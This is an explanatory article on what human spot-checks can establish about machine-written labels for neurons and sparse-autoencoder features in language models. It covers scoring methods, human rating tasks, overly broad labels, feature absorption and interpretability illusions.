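# What Human Spot-Checks Can Establish About Machine-Written Feature Labels

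## What is a feature label, and why does anyone check it by hand?

A feature label is a short natural-language description of what makes one unit inside a language model active, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in computer code". Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, use these labels to find out what a model represents as it processes text. Large models contain far too many units for people to describe, so other language models now write the labels and further models grade them. People check a small sample by hand. This spot-check is often the reason for trusting the rest of the labels, and how much trust it can justify depends on how the labels are produced.

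### Neurons, activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model contains units called neurons, and each neuron computes a number from a token and its context. This number is the neuron's activation at that token, and a neuron is silent where its activation is zero.

Describing a model neuron by neuron works badly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 exactly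 perpendicular directions, but for many more that are almost perpendicular. Almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other slightly, which does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to recover those directions. It starts from the model's internal state x, a list of numbers at one layer, and its encoder computes

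f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

where W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature. The decoder then rebuilds the state:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a sum of the active features' directions, each weighted by that feature's activation. Training pushes x̂ towards x while penalising large entries in f, which drives most entries to zero.

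The list f is much longer than x. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines an SAE that turns a state of 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features. If superposition is real, an SAE with only as many features as the state has dimensions would have to combine several concepts in one feature, which is the problem it was meant to solve. With a longer list, however, many different f could rebuild the same x. Requiring sparsity narrows the choice to those with few nonzero entries.

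The experimenter chooses how many features the list contains, and that choice changes what there is to label. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data in letters and digits. With 4,096, they found three. One responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The label "base64 strings" would be plausible for any of the three but too broad to be exact.

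In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained large SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. Labelling works in much the same way for neurons and SAE features, and the word "feature" can refer to either.

### From activating text to a score

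In an invented example, a feature responds to units of weight and volume in recipes. At first, the researchers know only its position in the list f.

Researchers first run the model under study, called the subject model, over a large body of text and record where the feature is active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used 10 million tokens for this step. This produces a set of passages such as "add 200 g of flour" and "two cups of milk". A language model called the explainer then receives some of these passages, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed, and writes a label. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer forty passages of 32 tokens each. For the recipe feature, the explainer might write "units of measurement", which fits every passage it received but is too broad.

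The scorer, also a language model, then receives the label and new passages without the activations, and predicts where the feature is active. Software scores the label by comparing these predictions with the real activations. Three versions of this test are common.

For a correlation score, or simulation score, the scorer predicts an activation p for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between these and the real activations a:

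r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

A correlation (r) of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means no linear relation. Suppose a scorer is given the label "units of measurement" for a recipe feature. On the five tokens "Add 200 g of flour", the real activations are 0, 2, 8, 0, 0 and the scorer predicts 0, 6, 6, 0, 0, so r is 0.79. On the six tokens "The road runs 40 km north", the feature's activation is 0 throughout, but the scorer predicts 6 for both "40" and "km". Over all eleven tokens, r drops to 0.52. A test on cookery text alone would not have shown that the label is too broad.

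In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and answers yes or no to whether the feature is active in each, instead of predicting activations token by token. Suppose the feature is active in five passages and silent in five others, and the scorer says yes to all the active ones plus two silent ones, a rainfall report and a road sign. The label's recall, the share of activating inputs that fit it, is 5 out of 5. Its precision, the share of fitting inputs that activate the feature, is 5 out of 7. A common summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and silent passages, which here is (5/5 + 3/5)/2 = 0.8.

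In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are instances of the label. Some marks are on tokens where the feature is active, and software has placed others on tokens where it isn't. Because fuzzing tests location, a label that names the right tokens but ignores their context can score well. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend running fuzzing and detection together.

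All these numbers depend on the mix of test passages. Paulo and colleagues put the activating contexts of an SAE feature at less than 0.01% of the relevant text. A label that fits every activating passage and wrongly fits just 1% of the inactive ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.995. But in a million ordinary passages, 100 of them activating, the label would also fit about 10,000 inactive ones, so its precision would be about 1%. Labels that are too broad can also get high correlation scores. In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gave the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A scorer that marks every "stop" can still reach a high correlation.

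### How labelling reached the millions

Until 2023, people wrote feature labels by hand. In May of that year Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write and score labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, GPT-2 XL processed 50,000 text excerpts, and GPT-4 wrote each label from the 20 on which the neuron responded most strongly, its top-activating examples. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. It said that, according to GPT-4, the labels scoring at least 0.8 accounted for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. This claim doesn't cover weaker activations.

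Researchers working on SAEs adopted the method, and its cost fell sharply. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features with an open model would cost $1,300, against roughly $200,000 by earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues later estimated that writing a million labels costs $200. By their figures, machine scoring costs more than labelling. Fuzzing with the open model Llama 70B costs $676 per 100,000 features, or about $6,800 per million, and the slowest form of simulation costs $18,700 per 100,000.

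Human effort did not grow at the same rate as machine labelling. In EleutherAI's comparison of explainers, the models labelled 350 features and a person labelled 35. Bricken and colleagues had one author score features and neurons by hand, without knowing which were which. They called the work labour-intensive and stopped at 162. Kim and colleagues observe that manual inspection in SAE studies typically covers around a hundred features.

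### The trust regress

Researchers usually rely on a label because it scored well, but the scorer is also a language model and can make mistakes. Kim and colleagues call this arrangement self-referential because language models both write the explanations and evaluate them.

The three tests above compare the scorer's predictions with real activations, which no model's opinion can alter. But an explainer and a scorer might both read certain words in a way that people do not, so a label could predict activations well and still misinform its human reader. Atkinson and Feucht call this worry steganography, and report that Bills and colleagues checked whether people preferred the higher-scoring labels. Other methods rely more heavily on the model's judgement. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate, from 0 to 3, how well a feature's description fitted the text on which the feature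 was active. They add in a footnote that they "manually checked a number of examples", but do not say how many.

The test items can also reveal the answer without the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs, covering 500 features of GPT-2 small, on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. Passages that did not activate the feature had 3.6 marks on average, while those that did had 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that counts marks and ignores the label. Given the number of marks in the non-activating passages, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers. On 500 further features, a version without that information scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the scorers.

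This result undermines treating a score of 0.84 as evidence about a label when a rule that ignores the label does better on the same items. It does not show that the scorers relied on the cues. Chen found no sign that they followed the count of marks, and the one scorer tested without the cues performed at the same level. Automatic scores can also depend on the label. On passages cut to remove the positional cue, another scorer averaged a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

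So the scorer needs a check. If another model supplies it, that model needs one too, and nothing in the procedure ends the series, a problem known as the trust regress. The usual proposal is to end it with human judgement, which others then rely on without a further check. Bricken and colleagues did so openly, writing that "we do not have any metric we trust more than human judgment". Kim and colleagues argue that human oversight remains essential for breaking the loop, and built their software around it. *From Input to Output* (2026) follows the same pattern on a small scale, with two researchers rating 40 features by hand to support an automatic score. Whether a person is a sound place to stop is a separate, partly philosophical question, and it is not yet clear what exactly the person would be vouching for.

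### Three claims a spot-check might support

The claim that a particular label is right concerns only one feature, and the evidence for it can be very good. For their Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues had about 1,000 activations rated across the whole range of strengths and tested the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. They also set the feature to ten times its maximum activation, after which the model described itself as the bridge. They chose this feature and three others because they had straightforward interpretations, and warned that the four were not representative. Such work can settle whether one label is right, but it provides almost no evidence about features nobody has examined.

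*Most labels are right* is a claim about a population of features, so testing it requires a random sample and a decision about which features to count. Bricken and colleagues left out 168 features that were never active and 292 that were active extremely rarely, out of 4,096. In the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, roughly 65% of the features were inactive over 10 million tokens. Including or excluding such features changes what "most features" means. The claim can also be true when many labels are wrong. If 95% of a million labels are right, 50,000 are wrong, and the percentage doesn't identify which ones. Someone who wants to use a particular label, say to watch for signs of deception, needs to know whether that label is right.

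The claim that *the labelling method is reliable* also covers labels that the same method would produce for another model or body of text. A method involves several choices, such as which examples the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that explainers shown only top-activating examples write concise labels that fit strong activations but miss weaker ones, while examples from the whole range of activations can lead to labels that are too broad. A rater who checks labels from a single run sees the results of only one combination of choices, however many labels they check.

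van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the choices deliberately: the body of text, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the label. Together these moved the scores more than the design of the SAE did, on both models and all four types of score they tried. Average scores looked steady, but scores for individual features did not. With a new random draw from the same text, the ten features with the best correlation scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict, or less. Detection was the most stable score overall, and even its top ten did no better under a new draw. These are results about scores, and a label may be perfectly good while its score jumps about. But they rule out one shortcut, which is to confirm by hand a few labels that scored well in one run and to infer from them that the method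 finds good labels in general.

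## What do people do when they check a feature or its label?

A rater, the person who checks by hand, can do any of four tasks: judge whether a feature is interpretable at all, judge whether a label fits the inputs that activate the feature most strongly, use the label to predict where the feature is active, or mark which inputs contain what the label names. Only the last three test a machine-written label. In the first, the rater studies the feature and comes up with their own explanation, so a good result is evidence about the feature, and the machine-written label could still be wrong.

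### Rating whether a feature is interpretable

Several early human studies of SAEs, in 2023 and 2024, used this task because researchers wanted to compare kinds of feature. Bricken and colleagues wanted to know whether SAE features make more sense to people than neurons do, and the author who scored both kinds blind worked from a written rubric. Under this rubric the rater begins by forming an interpretation from two sources. One is the text on which the feature is active. The other is the feature's positive logit effects, meaning the next tokens that it makes more likely. The rater then gives points for:

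- confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3)
- how consistent the strongly activating tokens are with it (0 to 5)
- how consistent the logit effects are with it (0 to 3)
- whether any logit effects that don't fit differ clearly in size from those that do (0 or 1)
- how specific the interpretation is (0 to 3)

The maximum is 14 and not 15, because the one-point item applies only when some logit effects fail to fit.

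Many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to respond to just one if the rater sees only their strongest activations, and Bricken and colleagues thought their own earlier work had relied too heavily on those. They therefore divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals, drew examples evenly from all of them, and used the rubric to score each interval separately against the interpretation of the whole feature. The author scored 412 intervals from the 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals. A score of 0 meant that the author could not form a hypothesis. Intervals with stronger activations fitted the interpretations better.

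The gap between 12 and 0 is wide enough to settle the comparison with neurons in that small model, at least for this rater. The rubric is less useful for judging whether an interpretation is exact. The team "very subjectively" regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable, but specificity accounts for only 3 of the 14 points, so an interpretation that was consistent with everything and not at all specific would still score 11. The specificity item also measures how specific the interpretation is, not whether it is as specific as the feature. For example, "units of measurement" is fairly specific but still too broad for the recipe feature.

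Later studies replaced the rubric with a single question. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) compared a new design, the Gated SAE, with the standard one. Five raters judged 150 features of the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven raters judged 192 features of Gemma-7B. The raters saw the features in random order, without knowing which SAE each came from. For each feature, they decided whether some explanation covered its behaviour, "in particular for its highest activating examples", typed in any explanation they found, and answered yes, maybe or no.

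With yes counted as 2, maybe as 1 and no as 0, the Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26). Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that the new features were at least comparable to the old ones, but did not claim that they were better. The analysis compared each rater's answers on one design with the same rater's answers on the other, so a lenient rater could not favour either design. But only one person rated each feature, so the study cannot show whether a second rater would have accepted the same explanation, or would have written a different one and also answered yes.

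In a later comparison on Gemma 2 9B, raters chose from the same three answers but saw activating examples from the full range of strengths. They judged whether a feature was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one kind of thing. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, for a total of 405 judgements. The SAEs covered three designs, Gated, TopK and JumpReLU, and raters found the features of all three about equally interpretable. Machine scoring in the same experiment covered 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs.

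Some raters have used a much finer scale. In 2024, machine learning researchers scored units of the small model Pythia-70M from 0 to 100. They were recruited through the Slack channel of ARENA, a group whose members are interested in AI safety. For each unit, they saw the tokens on which it was most active, some example passages, and the tokens whose probabilities changed most with the unit switched off. Random SAE features averaged 52.8 and random neurons 32.6, so features again outscored neurons, this time with a different model and different judges.

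The choice of features affected the scores even more than the choice between features and neurons. The 30 features with the largest estimated effect on a classifier of people's professions averaged 81.5, almost 29 points above the randomly chosen features. An average interpretability score is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers picked the features.

These raters also wrote a description of each feature. They tended to name a subject, such as "text about politics", and to overlook grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. A rater can therefore score a feature as perfectly interpretable and still be mistaken about what it responds to, because the score measures only whether the rater found an explanation that satisfied them.

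### Rating whether a label fits the strongest examples

In this task, the rater sees a label next to the feature's top-activating examples and judges how well they match. Researchers were using it on image networks by 2015, years before anyone used machines to label features in language models.

In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) labelled the neurons of two image networks with words from a list of 20,000 common English words. For each neuron, their method picks the word that best matches its activating images according to CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. To check the labels, they hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They tested 200 random neurons from each of five layers in each network, or every neuron where a layer had fewer than 200. Three raters per neuron saw its ten most activating images together with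 the label, and rated their agreement with it on a five-point scale.

The average rating was 3.57, between neutral and agreement. It was highest for the first layer tested in each network, at 3.83 and 3.90. As a control, Oikarinen and Weng labeled ten neurons per layer with random words, and these labels averaged 2.61. The real labels were clearly better, but the scale starts at 1, so they averaged 2.57 points above the minimum, compared with 1.61 for the random labels. Oikarinen and Weng attribute the random labels' high score to noise in crowdsourced ratings. Whatever the cause, the 3.57 average looks much less impressive beside this control, and many studies that use such scales report no control.

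In an earlier round, two evaluators answered yes, maybe or no for 500 random neurons and gave the same answer for 68.4% of them. The guidelines reserved "maybe" partly for labels that were accurate but too generic, so raters can catch some broad labels from the strongest examples alone. For example, Oikarinen and Weng marked "vehicles", a label from another method, as too generic for a neuron whose top images showed buses. But those images only suggest that the label is too broad. Raters can't tell whether a lorry would also activate the neuron, because none of the ten images shows one.

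*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that such a rating measures only the label's recall on strong activations. The rating excludes inputs that don't activate the feature, so a label can fit thousands of them without lowering its score.

Their example has a neuron that responds only to pets and six pictures: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The correct label, "pet", has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1. "Animal" also has a recall of 1, but its precision is 0.5 because the neuron doesn't respond to three of the six animals. "Dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67. A rater who sees only the three activating pictures would mark down "dog" but accept "animal" as readily as "pet", so the task catches labels that are too narrow but not those that are too broad.

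People checking labels don't see weak activations either. For the neurons that looked most interpretable, Oikarinen and Weng drew images at random from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations. The labels matched the top 0.1% quite well. At lower activations, the images began to show different things only slightly related to the label, although labels for simple properties such as colours still fit better.

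Researchers still use plausibility ratings. In *From Input to Output*, two raters worked without seeing the automatic scores or each other's answers, and a rating of at least 4 counted as a pass. The 40 features came from different layers and had low, middle and high automatic scores, which makes the sample more informative than one with only the best-scoring features.

A label that fits one feature well can also fit many others equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) measures how often this happens in a set of 722 SAE features that people annotated by hand. Of these, 82.1% share their annotation with at least one other feature, and 40.3% share it with at least nine others. Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits, and the annotations supply about 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to having to choose among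 2^2.85, or roughly seven, equally likely features.

Features share labels partly because the wording is short, with fewer than three words in the average annotation. Some of the features that share a label are in different layers of the model, where similar text may well activate more than one feature. Even so, someone who wants to find or switch off a particular feature needs to know which one a label refers to. A rater who sees one feature at a time has no chance to notice that other features have the same label.

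### Predicting activations from a label

In this task, a rater takes the scorer's place in a detection test. The rater's predictions are either right or wrong, so a rater who finds a label entirely convincing may still do badly.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, used the task on a search system for medical literature. Their SAE features respond to whole passages and search queries, not to single tokens. The explainer, a small medical language model, wrote each description from five passages and five queries that strongly activated the feature, plus two passages that did not activate it. Five medical experts then read descriptions and passages and predicted whether the feature would activate, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely yes). The test covered 30 features and 30 passages, half of them activating.

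The experts' average predictions correlated at 0.81 with the true answers. Their AUROC was 0.92, which is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen silent one. Taken as yes-or-no answers, the averages were right for 27 of the 30 passages. All three errors were on activating passages that the experts expected to be silent.

For these 30 features, the descriptions gave experts information they could use. But Bouchacourt and Brison drew the features at random from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the experts were checking descriptions that had already done well, which limits how far the result extends. Over a wider set of features and the same medical collection, a language model working from the same kind of description averaged a correlation of 0.44. That figure is not directly comparable with the experts' 0.81, because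 it averages separate correlations for each feature, while the experts' figure pools all 30 passages and the views of five people. Still, it is a reason not to treat 0.81 as typical of the descriptions as a whole.

The choice of passages matters as much as the choice of features. Bouchacourt and Brison modelled their human task on a machine version in which a passage counts as activating only if the feature is among the 20 strongest on it. In their main SAE, 64 features are active on each passage, so the test leaves out weaker activations. Non-activating passages can also be too easy. If a feature responds only to kidney stones and its label is "kidney disease", a passage about kidney failure would reveal the mistake, but one about acne would not. An absence of false alarms is therefore strong evidence of precision only if the non-activating passages include near misses.

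Raters can also do more of the machine's work themselves. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the explainer's and scorer's procedures on 30 SAE features of Gemma-2-2B, and each made 450 predictions. The main purpose was to find out whether a language model could replace human judges.

People can predict activations without any label, as they did in the largest human study of this kind. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine image networks. In the version with natural images, a participant saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. Participants were correct about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest and largest networks were no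 easier to understand than the oldest.

Those trials were as easy as the researchers could make them, because the two new pictures came from the extreme ends of the unit's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the networks with less extreme pictures, and accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile. Units that people understood well in the easy trials were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

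Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs that the less extreme pictures activated the unit for a separate reason, which people could not have learned from the reference pictures. The distribution of activations had a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of strong responses, so they regarded the harder trials as fair.

Because nobody wrote a label, the experiment tests the units and the example pictures, as an interpretability rating does. It is still relevant to labels, because a person who has studied a unit's strongest examples may understand them well without knowing much about the unit's ordinary behaviour. The same may be true of a rater who approves a label after looking at the same sort of examples.

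### Marking where the labelled concept is present

In the last task, the rater sees an input and the concept that the label names, and marks whether the input contains that concept. The rater does not see activations or predict what a network will do. Software then compares the marks with the recorded activations.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, introduced this design for image networks because earlier crowdsourced studies had measured only recall on the strongest examples. They draw inputs from beyond the top activations and score a label by the correlation between the concept's presence and the neuron's activation. A label that is too narrow or too broad gets a lower score.

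For the recipe feature with the label "units of measurement", a rater would mark "The road runs 40 km north" as containing a unit of measurement. That answer is correct, and it counts against the label because the feature does not activate on that sentence. When raters judge the label against top-activating examples, accurate answers support it instead, because every recipe shown contains a unit of measurement.

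Choosing the inputs is the hard part. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample may contain no examples of the one being checked. Marking a whole dataset would cost about $600 for a single neuron and label. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore sample some inputs more heavily than others and correct for this in the calculation.

Even a perfect correlation would show only what activates a feature in the dataset used, not how the feature affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues' older rubric included some evidence about output, through the logit effects, but they did not use it to judge machine-written labels.

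| Task | What a good result shows | Error that stays invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Rate whether a feature is interpretable | A person found an explanation that seemed to cover the feature | Any error in the machine-written label, which the rater never sees, and mistakes in the rater's own explanation |
| Rate whether a label fits the top-activating examples | The label has high recall on strong activations | Low precision, and a poor fit to weaker activations |
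| Predict activations from a label | People can use the label to tell activating inputs from silent ones in the test | Excess breadth, if the silent inputs include no near misses, and a poor fit to any activations that the test omits |
| Mark where the labelled concept is present | The label matches the feature's activity across the sampled range, in both recall and precision | Failures on kinds of input that the dataset lacks, and a wrong idea of what the feature does to the model's output |

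## Why do people accept labels that are plausible but imprecise?

Rating a label against top-activating examples is the most common human check, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), and raters are usually asked whether the label is both correct and plausible. Another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), calls an explanation plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct, and faithful if it accurately represents what the model is doing. Raters can judge whether a label is plausible from a handful of top-activating examples, but whether it is exact depends largely on inputs they never see.

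### What activating examples leave out

Any input either fits a label or does not, and either activates the feature or does not.

| | Feature active | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Input fits the label** | Supports the label | Shows that the label is too broad |
| **Input does not fit** | Shows that the label is too narrow | Supports the label |

A rater who looks only at activating examples sees only the left column, and so accepts labels that are too broad, such as "animal" for the pet neuron.

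Two cases from Neuronpedia show how far off a plausible label can be. One feature had a label about web development instructions, but it did not activate when *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested it on text generated from that label. It responds to code in the programming language Dart. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs", and text generated from that label also failed to activate it. It responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Someone reading a list of such titles would have no reason to object to the label, since "hates" is a third-person singular verb. Both cases come from a paper that promotes a rival explainer, so they don't indicate how common the error is.

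The problem probably grows with the size of the SAE. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which describes SAEs with up to 16 million features, calls overly broad explanations an "illusion" of interpretability and warns that the problem worsens as features get sparser and more specific. Everyday phrases don't become more specific at the same rate, so a label such as "base64 strings" can cover several narrower features.

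*Semantic Regexes* (2025) points out that the usual automatic scores, detection and fuzzing, are also high for labels that are slightly too broad. They therefore do little to correct a rater's mistake. If raters and scorers agree that a label is good, both may be missing the same inputs.

Showing inputs that don't activate the feature, alongside those that do, helps only if the data contain the right ones. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears in the dataset without "Hello" before it, the explainer will probably leave "Hello" out of the label, and the label will still get a perfect score. They checked how often their own labels were too broad by asking language models to turn some of them into regular expressions (exact text-matching patterns)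 and comparing the matches with the features' activity. Roughly half of these labels had an F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, above 99.5%, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Dugan and colleagues call this check informal, and it must work better for labels about wording than for labels about topics.

### An audit of the highest-scoring labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured the GPT-2 XL labels of Bills and colleagues more carefully. They drew 300 labels at random from the about 1,700 (0.6% of the total) that scored at least 0.8. They took each label literally, as a claim that the neuron is active on every string that fits the label and on no others.

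To measure precision, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those strings fitted the label. They then checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and excluded those that were wrong or ambiguous.

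Average precision was 0.64, meaning that the neurons did not activate on more than a third of the inputs that fitted their labels. Average recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the inputs that activated the neurons did not fit their labels. The average F1 was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real labels did carry information. But a neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on a sentence about Thursday, and it activated on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled "color-related words", activated on a sentence with "violet" and "pink" but not on one with "magenta".

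The audit counts any activation above zero. This makes it a strict test of recall, because a faint response to an unrelated word counts as much as a strong one. OpenAI had claimed only that these labels accounted for most of the top-activating behaviour, and a recall of 0.50 does not contradict that. The same rule makes the audit a lenient test of precision, because even the faintest response to a fitting input counts as a success. The precision of 0.64 is therefore more damaging than the recall of 0.50.

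F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original GPT-4 score, so within this group, labels with higher scores did not tend to be more exact. But all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation that exists across the full range of scores could easily disappear in such a narrow one.

### How a half-wrong label gets a perfect score

Huang and colleagues explain these results with an example. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". On a test set with equal numbers of both years, the label's precision is 0.50.

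The original score used ten texts for each neuron: five with top activations and five drawn at random. The five top texts contain "2000", so they fit the label. Only a random text that contains "2001" can expose the error. If n% of the texts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that all five random texts lack it is (1 − n%)^5, and the chance that at least one contains it is

1 − (1 − n%)^5 ≈ 5n%

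If one text in a thousand contains "2001", then n is 0.1 and the test has about a 0.5% chance of exposing the half-wrong label. The test would need roughly 3,000 random texts to have a 95% chance of catching the error.

Checkers are much more likely to find the error if the test texts are based on the label. If half of the possible texts contain "2000" and half contain "2001", five of them will reveal the error with probability 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%.

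A rater who sees only activating examples cannot find this error. Adding five random texts would make the check look much more balanced, but would raise the chance of finding the error to only 0.5%.

### Names taken from the strongest examples

Raters should find it easier to spot a label that is too narrow, because the inputs it misses do activate the feature. But many of those inputs activate it only weakly, so a page of top-activating examples leaves them out.

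The Golden Gate Bridge feature is the best-known case. In the graph that Templeton and colleagues published, a machine rated the typical text that activates this feature "irrelevant" to the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post, argues that the name describes only very high activations, and compares it to calling water "the drowning liquid". The post estimates by eye from the graph that these activations are less than 10% of the total, which would put the label's recall below 0.1 if every activation counts equally.

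Templeton and colleagues had already partly answered this criticism. They expect very weak activations to mean little and point out that the largest ones have the most impact on the model's behaviour. A reader replying to the post suggested weighting each activation by its strength. Suppose a feature has ten activations of strength 10 on text about the bridge and ninety of strength 1 on other text. The label then covers 10% of the activations by count, but 53% (100 out of 190) when they are weighted by strength. The same reader conceded that weak activations still matter, because removing them also makes the model's predictions worse, though by less.

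Texts that activate a feature only weakly still tend to have something in common. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used a task in which the judge picks out an intruder, an example that does not belong with the others. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for a feature's strongest activations than for its weakest, but it was well above chance even for the weakest. The task involves no label, so this result doesn't show that weakly activating texts fit the feature's name. The weak activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, include other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, so its name describes what activates it most but is a poor account of when it is active.

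The examples people see may also leave out some strong activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature with two unrelated triggers, Socrates and Los Angeles, that is active on only about 0.01% of tokens. If the explainer and the rater saw only passages about Socrates, both would label the feature "Socrates". A test on random texts would be unlikely to reveal the mistake, because the texts would probably include neither trigger.

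Sometimes a label names a meaning when the feature responds mostly to spelling. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines features of the open model Llama 3.1 8B. One feature, labelled "references to coffee", responds to the letters "coff" and so also to "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, labelled with the word "Morocco" and related concepts, also responds to other words containing "mor".

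Yet a feature in an earlier layer labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" did respond to coffee in English, German and Japanese text. The two coffee labels are nearly interchangeable, but only one describes its feature accurately. Ronge and colleagues present these features as examples and do not estimate how common such errors are.

### A pair of labels that look right separately

In 2026, an expert taking part in the study by Kim and colleagues found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". A second feature was active only on "state", and the first appeared to cover every other word beginning with "sta".

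Each label matched its own feature's examples, and the expert saw the problem only when reading the two side by side. The word "state" never appears in the "sta" feature's activating examples, but a rater reading a list of twenty examples would not notice that one word was missing. Anyone relying on the "sta" label would wrongly expect the feature to activate on "state", one of the most common words that fit the label.

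In feature absorption, a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, where another feature activates instead. *A is for Absorption* (2024) suggests that this partly explains why features fail to activate on inputs they seem to represent, and warns that studying mainly the top-activating examples may be misleading. Looking at more top-activating examples would not reveal the exceptions, since all of them would fit the label.

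### How readily people find a pattern

A careful rater could reason correctly and still accept all of these labels, because the evidence against them is missing. But people also see patterns in examples that have little to do with the feature.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, an early language model. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences that activated it most strongly in each of four text collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in one Wikipedia set described historical events and began with a date. Those from the novels described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A rater who saw only one collection would have had a clear and convincing interpretation,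 but it would have depended on which collection they saw. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the collections, each of which covers a narrow range of language. BERT also gives similar sentences similar internal states, so the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly are often alike in ways that the neuron may not be responding to.

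The researchers also tested their own judgement. Two annotators examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction in BERT's internal space, or a random draw of sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

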